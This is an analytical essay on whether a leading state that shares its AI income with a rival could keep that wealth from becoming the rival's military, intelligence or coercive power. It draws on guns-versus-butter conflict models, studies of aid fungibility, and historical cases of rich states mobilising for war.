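# Can shared AI wealth be kept from becoming military and coercive power?

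## What would it mean for a share of AI wealth to become power?

Advanced artificial intelligence may earn enormous sums for the companies that build it and the countries that host them. Groups with little else in common have proposed spreading those earnings more widely. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, cite the UN's advisory body on AI, which wants to support sustainable development, and Trump administration officials, who want American AI abroad to counter adversaries' influence in emerging markets. OpenAI's charter lists "broadly distributed benefits" as its first principle. But Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025), in *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, wrote that AI governance still lacked systematic mechanisms for sharing benefits.

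Most proposals to share AI wealth treat the gains as income to spend on clinics, schools and power grids, but recipients can also spend it on missiles, spies and police. Whether a country can give away part of its AI wealth and keep its security advantage depends on how much of that wealth the recipient turns into power, and how soon. A similar question arises within a country, where citizens might receive an AI dividend while the government keeps the surveillance systems.

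Suppose one of two rival states leads in AI and earns $2 trillion a year from it. The other agrees to stop racing in return for a fixed tenth of that income, $200 billion a year. Before they sign, the leader's finance minister says the money will pay for hospitals. The defence minister objects that the rival was going to build those hospitals anyway, so the payment would free its own money for other uses, which could include weapons.

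### Money, goods, labour and research

The leader could share its wealth in forms other than cash. Dennis and colleagues divide what it could share into financial proceeds, access to AI systems, and the resources for developing AI. Finished goods should be a fourth category, because medicine, for example, can't be given new tasks the way an AI system can.

Money is the most flexible form of shared AI wealth, because whoever receives it can spend it on AI access, computing power, or something unrelated to AI. Dennis and colleagues describe several ways to distribute it. One is a "Windfall Clause", under which AI companies would promise in advance to donate part of any profits above a very high threshold. Another is a public fund that would own shares in companies along the AI supply chain and pay out the dividends.

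Finished goods include medicines that AI helped to discover and power plants that it helped to design. Medicines have few military uses, but a power plant can run a hospital, an arms factory or a data centre, so even finished goods differ in how useful they are to a military.

AI labour is work done by AI systems, limited by the models and the computing power available to run them. The same system might process tax returns and sort intercepted messages. If the leader keeps the model on its own machines and supplies the labour through an online interface, it can cut off access.

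Research capacity is the ability to produce new technology, including new AI. It consists of computing power, data, training methods and skilled people, which work poorly apart. Dennis and colleagues note that data and algorithms have limited value to a country without the computing power and talent to train models with them. A country that has all of these produces inventions that neither side could have listed when they signed the deal, so research capacity is the hardest of the four to value.

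### Four kinds of power

Political scientists disagree about what power is, and the disagreement affects what would count as proof that a share of AI wealth had become power. John Mearsheimer, a leading realist, measures power by material assets. In *Wealth and Power*, a chapter of *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), he treats armies, with the air and naval forces that support them, as its core. The rival definition, which he attributes to Robert Dahl, is based on outcomes, so one state has power over another if it can make the other act differently. Mearsheimer objects that under this definition nobody can assess the balance of power until a dispute is over. It would also make Russia stronger than France in 1812, even though Napoleon invaded with 449,000 front-line troops against Russia's 211,000. He lost nearly all of his troops to weather, disease and a shrewd Russian retreat.

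For a leader deciding whether to sign, the asset measure is the more practical, since it needs a warning before the war. But armies are too narrow a measure for AI. A share could become any of four things:

- armed force, meaning weapons and the people or machines able to use them;
- intelligence, meaning knowledge of what others are doing and planning, including knowledge stolen from their computers;
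- economic leverage, meaning the ability to make another state pay for refusing a demand;
- control over people at home, through surveillance, policing and censorship.

A share of AI wealth can increase one kind of power without increasing another. Dennis and colleagues warn that advanced AI may help governments run intrusive surveillance regimes. A rival that used its share this way might become far more dangerous to its own citizens without becoming more dangerous to the leader. Sharing can also give the leader leverage over the recipient. If the recipient comes to rely on the leader's AI for growth and public services, the leader can threaten to withdraw it. The leader could also restrict a technology that trade would have spread anyway, then offer to lift the restriction in exchange for concessions.

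### The conversion chain

Conversion means turning an economic resource into the ability to defeat, threaten, spy on or control others. It takes several steps, and a country can fail at any of them. Tellis, Bially and colleagues (2000), in *Measuring National Power in the Postindustrial Age*, a RAND study for the US Army, started from two embarrassing cases. Broad indicators had ranked the Soviet Union and Iraq as significant powers; one collapsed from within and the other proved ineffectual in war. The study therefore separates a country's resources from the performance of its state and society, and both of these from military capability. For a transfer of AI wealth, that separation suggests a chain of six links:

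1. A resource arrives, as money, goods, AI labour or research capacity.
2. The government gains control of it, directly or through taxes. Wealth that households consume, or that officials steal, stops here.
3. The government decides to arm, when it could have spent the resource on something else.
4. Factories, laboratories or foreign sellers produce the weapons and systems.
5. The armed forces or security services make a working force out of them. Tellis and colleagues put training, doctrine, organisation, relations between soldiers and civilian leaders, and the capacity to innovate at this stage.
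6. The force has an effect on a rival, which gives way, holds back or loses.

The conversion rate is how much power a unit of the resource yields. Up to the fifth link, it is roughly a product of fractions. Suppose the rival's government gets hold of 80% of the $200 billion, spends a quarter of that on arms, and loses a quarter of the arms money to waste and poor training. Then 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.15, and the payment adds $30 billion a year of working military strength. Because the fractions multiply, a very low value at one link keeps the result low even if the others are high. For example, a government that doesn't want to arm gains little force from an excellent arms industry.

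The conversion lag is the total time it takes to turn shared wealth into power, adding up every step. If budgeting takes one year, production five and training two, the first payment becomes a usable force after eight years. A long lag gives the leader time to notice what is happening and stop paying. For intelligence or domestic surveillance, the lag may be much shorter, since an existing AI system needs no factory.

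The sixth link is hard to calculate this way. In *Power analysis*, Guzzini (2010) recounts how some scholars explained the American defeat in Vietnam as a "conversion failure", meaning that the United States had the power but lacked the will to use it. He objects that this explanation can fit any result after the fact. One response he describes is the political scientist David Baldwin's view that a resource counts as power only in relation to what the other party values, so a gun gives no power over someone who wants to die. The same $30 billion of forces might therefore deter one neighbour but not another, and no single conversion rate would cover both.

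### Latent power

Latent power is the wealth, population and technology from which a state could build military forces. Mearsheimer distinguishes it from the forces a state actually has, and adds that total output can be a poor guide to latent power. A better guide is "mobilizable wealth", the part a government could spend on defence. Britain and Russia had similar total output between 1815 and 1914, but Russian peasants ate much of what they grew, which left the state with less to spend and a weaker industrial base.

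The concept explains why the finance minister's answer might not satisfy the defence minister even if it were true. Mearsheimer observes that American leaders worried about Soviet economic growth and scientific achievements during the Cold War, and later about China while its army was still relatively weak, because of what each might eventually build. A rival that spends its whole share on hospitals, universities and power stations buys no weapons, but it gains a healthier and better-educated workforce and more electricity, so it could arm faster in ten years' time. Even though the conversion rate today is zero, the leader may still have reason to worry that the rival will later decide to arm.

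### Fungibility

Fungibility is how easily a resource given for one purpose can be used for another, or can free up other resources for it. *A Panel Data Analysis of the Fungibility of Foreign Aid* (Feyzioglu, Swaroop and Zhu, 1998) defines it using a model of a government that buys only defence and education. To illustrate, suppose the government has 100 of its own and spends 60 on defence and 40 on education. A donor then gives it 20, only for education. If the aid is fully fungible, the government treats the total of 120 as its own and, keeping the same proportions, spends 72 on defence and 48 on education. All the donor's money went to education, but defence spending still rose by 12 because the government moved 12 of its own money out of education. If the aid is not fungible at all, defence stays at 60 and education rises to 60. If it is partly fungible, the result falls in between.

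A donor who wants the second result has to know what the government would have spent without the aid. This is hard to know, according to Feyzioglu and colleagues, because a developing country's own revenue swings from year to year, several donors may give at once without coordinating, and some aid never passes through the budget. In their main sample of 14 developing countries between 1971 and 1990, governments that received cheap loans for agriculture, education and energy cut their own spending in those sectors and used the money elsewhere, while loans for transport and communication went where the lenders intended. The diverted money did not necessarily go to the army, but the result shows that a transfer's stated purpose is weak evidence of its effect.

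Power is much less fungible than money. Guzzini takes this point from the French thinker Raymond Aron, who argued that world politics has no common standard of value like the one money gives economists. Nuclear weapons, for example, may do little to get another country to change its monetary policy. Our rival can therefore turn cash into almost any kind of power, but once it has bought missiles, it cannot easily trade them for influence over its neighbours' banks.

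### Benefit-sharing and power-sharing

Using these ideas, we can distinguish two kinds of deal. Benefit-sharing passes on gains from AI while leaving the relative power of giver and recipient roughly unchanged. Power-sharing passes on gains from AI, or control over it, in a way that markedly strengthens the recipient relative to the giver. Many writers, including Dennis and colleagues, use "benefit sharing" more loosely, for any effort to widen access to what AI produces. Aid, infrastructure and monitored use of a model normally count as benefit-sharing. Power-sharing includes giving the recipient a copy of the leading model to run for itself, offensive weapons, or a veto over what the leader develops or deploys.

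The line between benefit-sharing and power-sharing is blurry. For example, a modest grant is a standard example of benefit-sharing, but a very large payment that the giver can never take back starts to look like power-sharing, even if the contract doesn't mention weapons.

Whether the deal shares power also depends on what it is compared with. Suppose that before AI the leader added $900 billion a year of working military strength and the rival added $300 billion, a ratio of three to one. Under the deal, the leader keeps $1.8 trillion of its AI income and turns 5% of that into forces, adding another $90 billion. The rival converts its share at the 15% worked out above and adds $30 billion. The totals are $990 billion and $330 billion, still three to one, so compared with the past, the deal is benefit-sharing. Had the leader kept all $2 trillion, the totals would have been $1,000 billion and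 $300 billion, or 3.3 to one, so compared with paying nothing, the leader has given up some of its advantage. If the rival doubles the fraction it spends on arms, the ratio falls to 2.75 to one, and the deal has shared power by either comparison even though its terms are unchanged. The ratio might have been different again if the rival had refused the deal and kept racing.

Making the payment revocable protects the leader but also gives it leverage over the recipient, which may doubt that the money will keep coming once it has given up its own AI programme. This is one form of the commitment problem, in which a deal both sides want fails because one of them cannot guarantee that it will keep its promise later.

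### Three answers to the defence minister

One answer is that output is separable, meaning the leader can share what AI produces and keep what makes the leader strong. The best evidence comes from narrow cases. Dennis and colleagues judge that AI applications for health care, farming or public services raise fewer dual-use concerns than general-purpose systems, and they recommend starting with those applications and basic digital infrastructure. They are much less confident about sharing general systems with the security-relevant abilities left out, which they expect to be difficult and perhaps of little value to the recipient. Separability looks plausible for a crop-disease detector, but it is a much bolder claim about $200 billion a year in cash.

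The opposite answer is that output quickly becomes power, however it is labelled. Fungibility and the idea of latent power both support this answer. Mearsheimer wrote in 2001 that China, if it became especially wealthy, could readily become a military superpower. Saying that it could do so covers only the first of the six links in the chain, and his own chapter gives many reasons for caution about speed. States convert different portions of their wealth, with different efficiency, into different kinds of forces. By 1987 Japan appears to have had a larger economy than the Soviet Union, but it was not a great power, partly because the United States, which kept troops there, did not want it to become one.

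Whether shared wealth becomes power also depends on what the leader shares and who controls the supply. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, consider this from the perspective of poorer countries. They expect sharing on American or Chinese terms to concentrate power further, because the recipient gets the use of AI while the supplier keeps the means of making it. They suggest that recipients use their bargaining power. India, for example, might use its huge market for technology companies to demand frontier systems together with what it needs to build its own. On this view, a defence minister learns rather little from the size of the payment alone. A rival that can buy chips, models and weapons on an open market could turn $200 billion a year into a great deal of force, but it may be unable to buy the AI that decides wars if the leader is the only seller.

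## When does a richer rival buy more guns rather than more butter?

The third link in the conversion chain is the government's decision to arm. Economists study this decision with guns-versus-butter models. "Butter" stands for everything a country consumes, including hospitals, and "guns" for everything it uses to take a rival's output or protect its own. Making more guns means making less butter, because the same workers can't make both at once.

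In such a model, a country with nothing to seize from others and nothing to fear from them would make no guns, however rich it became. New wealth leads a rival to arm only if it changes what a gun costs, or what a gun can win or protect.

### What peace costs

In *Guns, Butter, and Anarchy*, Powell (1993) modelled two states that repeatedly decide how much of their resources to spend on arms and whether to attack. Peace holds as long as neither state expects to do better by attacking than by accepting the status quo.

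In a simplified example, two states each have an income of 100 a year and spend m of it on arms, leaving 100 − m to consume in peacetime. If one attacks, the winner takes both economies and, with no rival left, stops arming. If war destroys 30% of output, the winner gets 140 a year. An evenly matched attacker wins half the time, so attacking is worth 70 a year on average, and peace is better as long as m stays below 30. But m can't be too low either, because a state that neglects its defences gives its rival better than even odds. If it takes 20 to deter an attack, each state spends a fifth of its income every year on weapons it never uses.

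Powell proved that under certain conditions a peace of this kind exists, and that one peaceful outcome is better for both states than all the others. In the simplified example, doubling both states' incomes would double every number, so they would buy twice as many arms and be no closer to war.

The cost of deterrence can also undermine peace. Fearon (2018), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, pointed out that a state that arms to deter its rival has less left to enjoy in peacetime, and so less reason to keep the peace. Its rival then has to arm more heavily to deter it, which makes peace less attractive to the rival too. Trager (2024), in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, showed that as attacking becomes easier compared with defending, states at peace must spend more on deterrence and are worse off. In the example, if an attacker's odds rise from 50%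 to 60%, attacking is worth 84 a year, and peace fails once arms cost each side more than 16. Technology that helps an attacker could therefore end a peace that would have survived a gift of food of the same value.

### Two kinds of technology

Camacho, Garfinkel and colleagues (2022), in *Output Insecurity and Ownership Disputes as Barriers to Technology Diffusion*, asked what happens when one country can pass its technology to the other. Their model has a technology leader and a laggard. Each starts with resources R, such as labour, and its general technology α turns these into an effective endowment:

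H = αR

The country puts G units of this endowment into guns and the rest into butter. A second technology, β, sets how much butter each unit makes:

X = β(H − G)

A higher α raises the output of both guns and butter, so it represents dual-use technology. A higher β raises only the output of butter, so it represents civilian-only technology.

Output security, written σ, is the fraction of a country's output that a rival cannot take or extort by force. The rest of both countries' butter goes into a common pool, which they divide in proportion to their guns. With φ for a country's share of all guns, its payoff is:

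U = σX + (1 − σ) × φ × (butter of both countries)

The division of the pool could stand for a war, or for a negotiation in which the better-armed side gets better terms. First, the leader decides whether to offer its technology, and the laggard decides whether to accept. Then both choose how many guns to buy, at the same time.

Each country keeps adding guns until one more would cost as much butter as it wins. In symbols:

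(1 − σ) × (butter of both) × (rival's guns) ÷ (all guns)² = β × [σ + (1 − σ)φ]

The left side is the extra butter that one more gun takes from the pool. The right side is the butter the country gives up by making that gun. It produces β fewer units of butter, of which it would have kept the secure fraction and its share of the rest. If output is perfectly secure (σ = 1), the left side is zero, so nobody arms and the leader loses nothing by sharing its technology.

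### Sharing dual-use technology

When the two countries differ only in α, and β is 1 for both, the condition above has a simple solution. Each country makes the same number of guns:

G = (1 − σ)(H₁ + H₂) ÷ 4

Raising the laggard's α raises H₂, so both countries arm more. The laggard has more to make guns with, and both have a larger pool to fight over. The exception is a laggard so poor that G exceeds its whole endowment. It puts everything into guns and lives off what it can take.

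Suppose R is 1 for both countries, the leader has α = 3, the laggard has α = 0.25, and no output is secure (σ = 0). The formula gives G = 0.81, which is more than the laggard can make, so it makes 0.25 guns and no butter. The leader's best reply is 0.65 guns, which leaves it 2.35 units of butter. It holds 72% of the guns, so it keeps 72% of the butter, for a payoff of 1.70. If the leader shared its technology in full, both countries would have α = 3 and would make 1.5 guns and 1.5 units of butter each. They would split the 3 units of butter equally, and the leader's payoff would fall to 1.50, so it refuses to share.

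The refusal is wasteful, since sharing would have raised the two countries' combined payoff from 2.35 to 3. The laggard would gain 0.85 and the leader would lose only 0.20, so in principle the laggard could promise to compensate the leader and still be better off. But it would have to keep that promise after becoming as strong as the leader, which is the commitment problem again.

With σ = 0.8, the same transfer benefits the leader. It raises each country's guns from about 0.16 to 0.30 and the leader's payoff from 2.56 to 2.70. The leader gains even though the rival nearly doubles its guns, because the rival now contributes far more butter to the small part of output that is open to dispute.

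| Technology shared | σ | Laggard's level | Leader's guns | Laggard's guns | Leader's payoff | Laggard's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dual-use (leader α = 3) | 0 | 0.25 → 3 | 0.65 → 1.50 | 0.25 → 1.50 | 1.70 → 1.50 | 0.65 → 1.50 |
| Dual-use (leader α = 3) | 0.8 | 0.25 → 3 | 0.16 → 0.30 | 0.16 → 0.30 | 2.56 → 2.70 | 0.36 → 2.70 |
| Civilian-only (leader β = 4) | 0 | 1 → 4 | 0.42 → 0.50 | 0.83 → 0.50 | 0.83 → 2.00 | 1.67 → 2.00 |

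Camacho and colleagues call the refusal a "low-technology trap" because the countries furthest behind stay behind. With σ = 0, the leader's payoff falls to a low of 1.0 as the laggard's α rises from zero to 1, a third of the leader's level, and then rises again. A leader deciding whether to share all its technology will refuse if the laggard starts below 0.375, an eighth of the leader's level, and agree if it starts above that. Partial sharing can be worse for the leader than sharing fully or not at all. If the laggard can absorb only enough technology to reach a third of the leader's level, the leader refuses wherever the laggard starts.

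The table also shows why a weaker country might oppose better protection for output. Before any transfer, the laggard gets 0.65 when no output is secure but only 0.36 when σ is 0.8, because it can get less of the leader's butter.

### Sharing civilian-only technology

A higher β makes the laggard's workers more productive at making butter but no better at making guns. The laggard now gives up more butter for each gun, so it makes fewer guns. The leader gives up the same amount of butter per gun as before, but there is more butter to win, so it makes more guns.

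In the table's last case, both countries have H = 1, the leader has β = 4 and the laggard has β = 1. The laggard starts with 0.83 guns to the leader's 0.42, so it takes two-thirds of the 2.5 units of butter the two produce, nearly all of which the leader made. After the transfer, each has 0.5 guns and 2 units of butter. The leader's payoff rises from 0.83 to 2, and the total number of guns falls from 1.25 to 1.

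The leader never loses by sharing this kind of technology, but the laggard can lose by accepting it. This happens when the laggard is far behind, some but not too much of its output is secure (σ between 0 and about 0.71), and it can absorb only part of what the leader offers. For example, with σ = 0.5 and the leader's β at 4, raising the laggard's β from 0.2 to 0.5 cuts the laggard's payoff from about 1.77 to 1.68. The laggard makes a little more butter but has fewer guns, while the leader's guns increase by about 70%. If the laggard could reach the leader's level, its payoff would be 3. Camacho and colleagues therefore suggest that the leader offer technical help so that the laggard can absorb the whole technology.

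The paper also tests a technology that improves only guns. Sharing it always makes the leader worse off, whatever the gap between the two countries, and reduces total butter production.

### Sharing cash

Camacho and colleagues mostly study technology, which the leader keeps after sharing it, whereas it has to give up any money it shares. We can model the ministers' deal by having the leader from the dual-use example give a tenth of its endowment to the laggard. The leader's endowment then falls from 3 to 2.7, and the laggard's rises from 0.25 to 0.55.

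With σ = 0, the laggard puts the entire gift into guns, and the leader arms more in response. The leader's payoff falls from 1.70 to 1.13, a loss of 0.57 from a gift of 0.30. With σ = 0.8, each country's arms depend on the sum of the two endowments, which the gift leaves unchanged, so neither side makes more guns and the laggard spends the whole gift on butter. The leader's payoff falls by 0.24, a little less than the gift.

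A country would thus spend the same gift entirely on guns or entirely on butter, depending on how much of its own output each side can lose to force. This result can't be applied directly because it assumes that people value each extra unit of butter as much as the last. If they value each extra unit less as they get richer, a wealthier rival will buy some of both.

### The paradox of power

In all these cases the poorer country spends a larger share of what it has on guns. In the first, the laggard has a twelfth of the leader's endowment but spends all of it on arms, while the leader spends 22%, so the laggard holds 28% of the guns. Hirshleifer named and explained this pattern in *The Paradox of Power* (1991). The poorer side has less butter to lose and more to win, so it fights harder and often improves its position relative to the richer side.

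The paradox complicates the defence minister's fear. A very poor rival turns most of any gain into arms, but as it catches up it spends more of each gain on butter, as the leader does. Going by the model, the most dangerous recipient of a dual-use technology is a rival that is far behind and improves only a little.

Hirshleifer found an exception in which the richer side pulls ahead. This happens when conflict is decisive enough, meaning that a modest advantage in arms brings a large advantage in the outcome. A country with twice as many guns as its rival takes two-thirds of the pool if shares are proportional to the number of guns, but eight-ninths if they are proportional to the cube of that number.

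### Trade when conflict may come

*Prudence versus predation and the gains from trade* (Garfinkel, Syropoulos and Zylkin, 2022) examines a slower form of sharing. Two countries are at peace today and know the probability of conflict tomorrow. Today each divides its income between consumption, saving and arms. If peace lasts, each keeps its savings. If conflict comes, they divide their combined savings according to their arms. In this model, people do value extra consumption less as they get richer.

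Under these assumptions, a country that grows richer always buys more arms, but its arms grow by a smaller percentage than its income, while its savings grow by a larger percentage. Its rival responds by arming more. Growth in a small country harms a much larger rival, because the harm from the small country's extra arms outweighs the benefit from its extra savings. Once the two are closer in size, the larger country also benefits from the smaller one's growth.

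Trade raises both countries' incomes but raises the smaller one's by a larger percentage. In an example from Garfinkel and colleagues with a 90% chance of conflict, a country nine times the size of its rival gains about 6% in income from trade, while the rival gains about 84%. The rival's share of the pool in a conflict rises from 27% to 33%, and the larger country is almost exactly as well off as without trade. A country nineteen times its rival's size would do better to refuse to trade. When conflict is less likely, trade is generally worthwhile for the larger country across wider gaps in size.

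Garfinkel and colleagues relate their model to three historical rivalries. Britain and Germany had economies of similar size, and their trade grew until the First World War began, even though British banks and colonial raw materials were supporting the industry behind the German navy. Japan depended much more on the United States than the reverse. Between 1937 and 1940 it imported 90% of its petroleum, and 66% of those imports were American. From 1939 to 1941 the United States cut trade with Japan by more than half while doubling its military spending. The United States later moved faster against the Soviet Union, with export controls in place by 1949. Its allies began dropping their sanctions in 1954, once they no longer expected a war. The cases fit the model, but the researchers chose them as illustrations and don't claim that they prove it.

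If the larger rival refuses to trade, the smaller one may be able to buy from another country. When Garfinkel and colleagues added a third, neutral country, they found that the larger rival could still prefer an embargo to free trade, but in fewer cases as the neutral country's economy grew. A blockade, which also cuts the smaller rival off from the neutral country, worked better for the larger rival, especially when the neutral country was large.

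### How far to trust the models

These models cover only one step between shared wealth and military or coercive power. In Camacho and colleagues' model, a unit of endowment becomes a gun immediately, with nothing lost to waste or theft by officials. The model therefore gives roughly an upper limit on how much a government could arm if it wanted to.

The model also has a single period, so the leader can't cut off supply after seeing what the laggard does, and neither side can build up a stockpile. Adding periods does not clearly favour sharing. When Garfinkel and colleagues extended their trade model from two periods to three, the harm to the larger country shrank when the size gap was moderate but grew when it was very large.

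War destroys nothing in the Camacho model. Camacho and colleagues note that if conflict destroyed a fixed fraction of all output, payoffs would fall but neither country would change its number of guns. This is because the dispute in their model always happens. Destruction matters much more when countries can choose peace. In *Self-Enforcing Peace Agreements that Preserve the Status Quo*, Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2019) let two sides choose between war and a peace without any arms. Whether peace emerges depends on how destructive war is, how secure output is, and how evenly resources are initially divided between the two sides. Camacho and colleagues explain that in models of this type, the poorer country tends to be the one tempted to attack, because it has more to gain. A payment from the richer country narrows the gap and weakens the temptation. This is the best theoretical support for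 the finance minister, since it means sharing wealth might prevent the war both ministers fear.

The model also omits nuclear weapons. Seizing factories from a country that can retaliate with them would be suicidal, so σ for those factories is close to 1. But few people would expect a nuclear strike over stolen designs, pressure on an ally or a disputed shipping lane. Two nuclear powers might therefore have very secure territory but still contest much of what they produce and trade, and no single value of σ would describe them.

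### Which parameter does general AI resemble?

A general-purpose AI system looks most like α, because the same system can help to design an engine for a tractor or a tank. AI labour raises R by adding to a country's workforce, research capacity raises α, and money can buy either labour or research capacity. All three raise H, which gives the laggard more to make guns with. A tool with one civilian use, such as a model that detects crop disease, is closer to β. A leader whose output is insecure and whose rival is far behind would gain by sharing the crop tool but might lose by sharing the general system.

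But Camacho and colleagues began with American restrictions on technology for China, including the semiconductor controls of October 2022, and China is far from the least technologically advanced country. In their basic model, a leader has little reason to refuse to share technology with a close competitor. An extension of the model explains such a refusal better. It adds a second input to butter production, such as land, that technology cannot increase, so each additional worker adds less butter than the one before. The laggard then puts more of any improvement into guns. When no output is secure, two equal countries each spend half their endowment on guns in the basic model. In the extension, they each spend two-thirds if doubling the workers who make butter raises butter output by only about 41%. If returns to labor diminish strongly enough, the leader loses by sharing dual-use technology,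 however small the technology gap.

That could apply to AI if AI labour became plentiful while land and electricity stayed scarce, because extra AI workers might soon add little to civilian output. But this assumes that guns need no scarce input of their own. If weapons depend on metals, explosives or factory space that AI cannot quickly supply, a richer rival would have less incentive to buy more guns.

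AI may also change σ and how decisive conflict is. Systems that break into computer networks make designs, data and money easier to steal, which lowers σ, while systems that find and fix weaknesses raise it. If a small lead in military AI were enough to win outright, conflict would be more decisive, and Hirshleifer's exception would favour the richer side. A leader that shares a general AI system could therefore change α, σ and the decisiveness of conflict at once, whereas Camacho and colleagues vary one at a time.

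## How reliably has national wealth become military strength?

In guns-versus-butter models, a government that wants military forces gets them immediately. Real governments have taken from a year to several decades to build them, and some rich ones never built the forces they could afford. The defence minister in our example therefore needs to know whether the rival could turn $200 billion a year into working forces and whether it would choose to.

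### Wealth as the raw material of force

In *The War Potential of Nations* (1956), the political economist Klaus Knorr split a country's capacity for war into three parts. Economic capacity limits how much the country can produce. Administrative competence affects how well its officials can redirect that production to war, and motivation affects how much its people will give up for the war effort.

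The historian Paul Kennedy made the best-known case that military power depends on wealth in *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987), which follows the leading states from 1500 onwards. He argued that a state needs wealth to support its armed forces and armed forces to protect its wealth, so over the long run the strongest economies have tended to become the strongest military powers. But he also noticed that a fast-growing country, such as Britain in the 1860s or the United States in the 1890s, may prefer to keep getting richer and may not turn to arms until half a century later.

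Russia's two world wars show how much industry can matter. *Wealth and Power*, Mearsheimer's chapter, compares Russian and German arms output in each war. Between 1914 and 1917, a half-industrialised Russia built 3,500 aircraft to Germany's 47,300, and 28,000 machine guns to Germany's 280,000. In 1915 some Russian soldiers had to wait for a comrade to fall before they got a rifle. Stalin then forced the country through rapid industrialisation, and between 1941 and 1945 Soviet factories built 102,600 aircraft to Germany's 76,200. Germany had needed less than half of its army to defeat Russia in the first war, but in the second the Red Army defeated most of the German army.

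### Why rich states build less than they could

Mearsheimer also gives reasons why a rich state might limit its military, including that more forces may bring little extra advantage. Between 1840 and 1860 Britain had close to 70% of the industrial wealth of Europe's great powers, but it spent a smaller share of its wealth on defence than any of its rivals did. A large army would have struggled to cross the Channel and invade the continent, and Britain did not need one to defend itself. The United States was rich enough to be a great power by 1850 but did not start building forces to match until around 1898, because a small army was enough to dominate its own hemisphere.

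Leaders may also fear that military spending will damage the economy that pays for it. British governments held down defence budgets for much of the 1930s for this reason, and called the economy the "fourth arm of defence". Rich allies can also reduce the need for a large military budget. During the Cold War the United States devoted a smaller share of its wealth to defence than the Soviet Union did, partly because American allies such as West Germany and Japan were richer than Soviet allies such as Poland and Hungary.

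A rich country's reasons for military restraint can disappear quickly. The economic historian Mark Harrison estimates that Britain's military spending rose from 15% of national income in 1939 to 44% in 1940. Years of restraint by a rich rival are therefore weak evidence about what it would do in a crisis.

### Gross and net resources

Most studies measure a country's resources by its gross domestic product (GDP) or by the Composite Indicator of National Capability, an index that combines population, urban population, steel, energy, troops and military spending. The political scientist Michael Beckley objected in *The Power of Nations* (2018) that both measures count what a country has without deducting what it needs to sustain itself. A large population produces a lot, but it also has to eat, and the government has to police and protect it. He argued that power depends on what remains after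 those costs, which he called net resources.

Suppose country A has a billion people who each produce $2,000 a year, and country B has 100 million who each produce $15,000. A has the larger GDP, at $2 trillion to B's $1.5 trillion. But if feeding, policing and protecting each person costs $1,500 a year, A has $0.5 trillion left and B has $1.35 trillion.

Nobody has reliable figures for these costs over two centuries, so Beckley used a proxy:

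net resources ≈ GDP × GDP per person

The second term lowers the score of countries that are large but poor. In the example, the proxy puts B at about 5.6 times A's strength, while deducting the costs directly puts it at 2.7 times. The proxy ranks the countries correctly but can be far off on the size of the gap.

Net resources matter for our two ministers because a share of AI wealth adds income without adding people to support. If A received $200 billion a year, its total income would rise by 10%, but what remains after supporting its population would rise by 40%, from $500 billion to $700 billion. A payment that is small relative to a poor, populous rival's GDP may therefore be large relative to what its government can spend on power. The effect would be smaller if the public insisted on a higher standard of living in return.

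Beckley first tested the idea on long rivalries in which gross and net resources favored different sides, including Britain against China in the nineteenth century. China had the larger economy during both Opium Wars and lost both. He then compared the measures across wars and disputes involving great powers over the past 200 years. The side with more net resources won roughly 70% to 80% of the time, a better record than either GDP or the composite index. He also replaced the original measures in recently published studies with his proxy, which fitted the data better in most of them.

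The side with fewer resources still wins 20% to 30% of contests. Random guessing would be right half the time, so forecasts based on net resources are about halfway between a coin toss and certainty. Wealth may matter more than these figures suggest, because a hopelessly outmatched state often gives way before a dispute begins and so never enters the data.

### Objections to Beckley's measure

Beckley's book *Unrivaled* applied this approach to the United States and China. In *Roundtable 11-11 on Unrivaled*, introduced by Layne, Emma Ashford accepted the case for counting costs but pointed out that the proxy leaves out several things Beckley considers important, such as security costs and human capital. She also found the book's accounting uneven because it counts domestic security as a cost for China but leaves out the American National Guard and a separate American fund for fighting wars.

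Joshua Shifrinson's objection matters more for a sharing deal. He argued that a state may be able to compete with a richer one once its resources cross some threshold, and Beckley doesn't say where that threshold lies. The Soviet Union competed with the United States for four decades, although its GDP was never more than 40% of American GDP and its economy was notoriously inefficient. If Shifrinson is right, the leader could stay far ahead on every measure of resources and still face a dangerous rival.

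Mauro Gilli worried that a technological revolution could change which resources produce power, as computers did late in the Cold War. The chief of the Soviet general staff admitted in 1983 that his country could not match American weapons for "a generation or two", because modern arms depended on computers and the Soviet Union had too few. AI might be another such change, and two centuries of data on steel, population and GDP would then be a poorer guide to military strength.

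The military analyst Stephen Biddle wrote that standard measures of capability are no better than "coin flips" at predicting who wins. He thinks how armies fight matters more, including how well they use cover, spread out and combine different weapons. The 1991 Gulf War shows how badly counts of troops and equipment can mislead. The best forecast of American casualties was three times too high, and most were more than ten times too high.

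*Economic Development and Military Effectiveness* (Beckley 2010) had already answered part of this objection. In hundreds of battles between 1898 and 1987, the side with the more developed economy usually fought better, soldier for soldier. When Beckley held development constant, culture and education made no significant difference, and democracy seemed to make armies slightly worse. This evidence suggests that a developed economy helps a country turn weapons into a working force, the fifth link in the conversion chain, as well as produce them. But development takes decades, and a government that suddenly receives income from abroad may have the money without the development.

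Fix (2026) argues that the 2026 war between the United States and Iran shows military spending to be a misleading measure of might, because the United States failed to achieve its aims even though the Pentagon outspends Iran's armed forces more than a hundredfold. One war can't settle that. Even a force that can destroy almost any target may be unable to achieve its political aims, in which case the failure lies in turning military capability into political results, rather than in an earlier step from wealth to military strength.

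### The fastest large conversion

American mobilisation in the Second World War is the standard example of a rich country arming quickly. Harrison estimates that military spending rose from 2% of national income in 1940 to 42% in 1943. Arms production rose from $1.5 billion to $37.5 billion in 1944 dollars over the same three years, according to Kennedy. By 1943 the United States was making about twice as many arms as Germany and Japan combined. Its output of military aircraft rose from about 6,000 in 1940 to more than 95,000 in 1944. The war cost the country roughly $306 billion, which *Wealth and Power* puts at about three times its total output in 1940.

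Even so, individual projects took time. Ford broke ground on its Willow Run bomber plant in April 1941, finished its first complete bomber in the autumn of 1942, and didn't reach a rate of about one an hour until 1944. The army grew from about 270,000 soldiers in 1940 to more than 8 million in 1945, but German troops badly beat some of its inexperienced units at Kasserine Pass in Tunisia in February 1943, more than a year after the United States entered the war.

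The country also had unusual advantages. About one worker in seven was unemployed in 1940, so arms factories could hire without taking many people from other jobs. It had the world's largest car industry, whose engineers already knew how to mass-produce complicated machines, and no enemy bombed its factories. A rival with full employment and little manufacturing couldn't expect to repeat this with the same share of its income.

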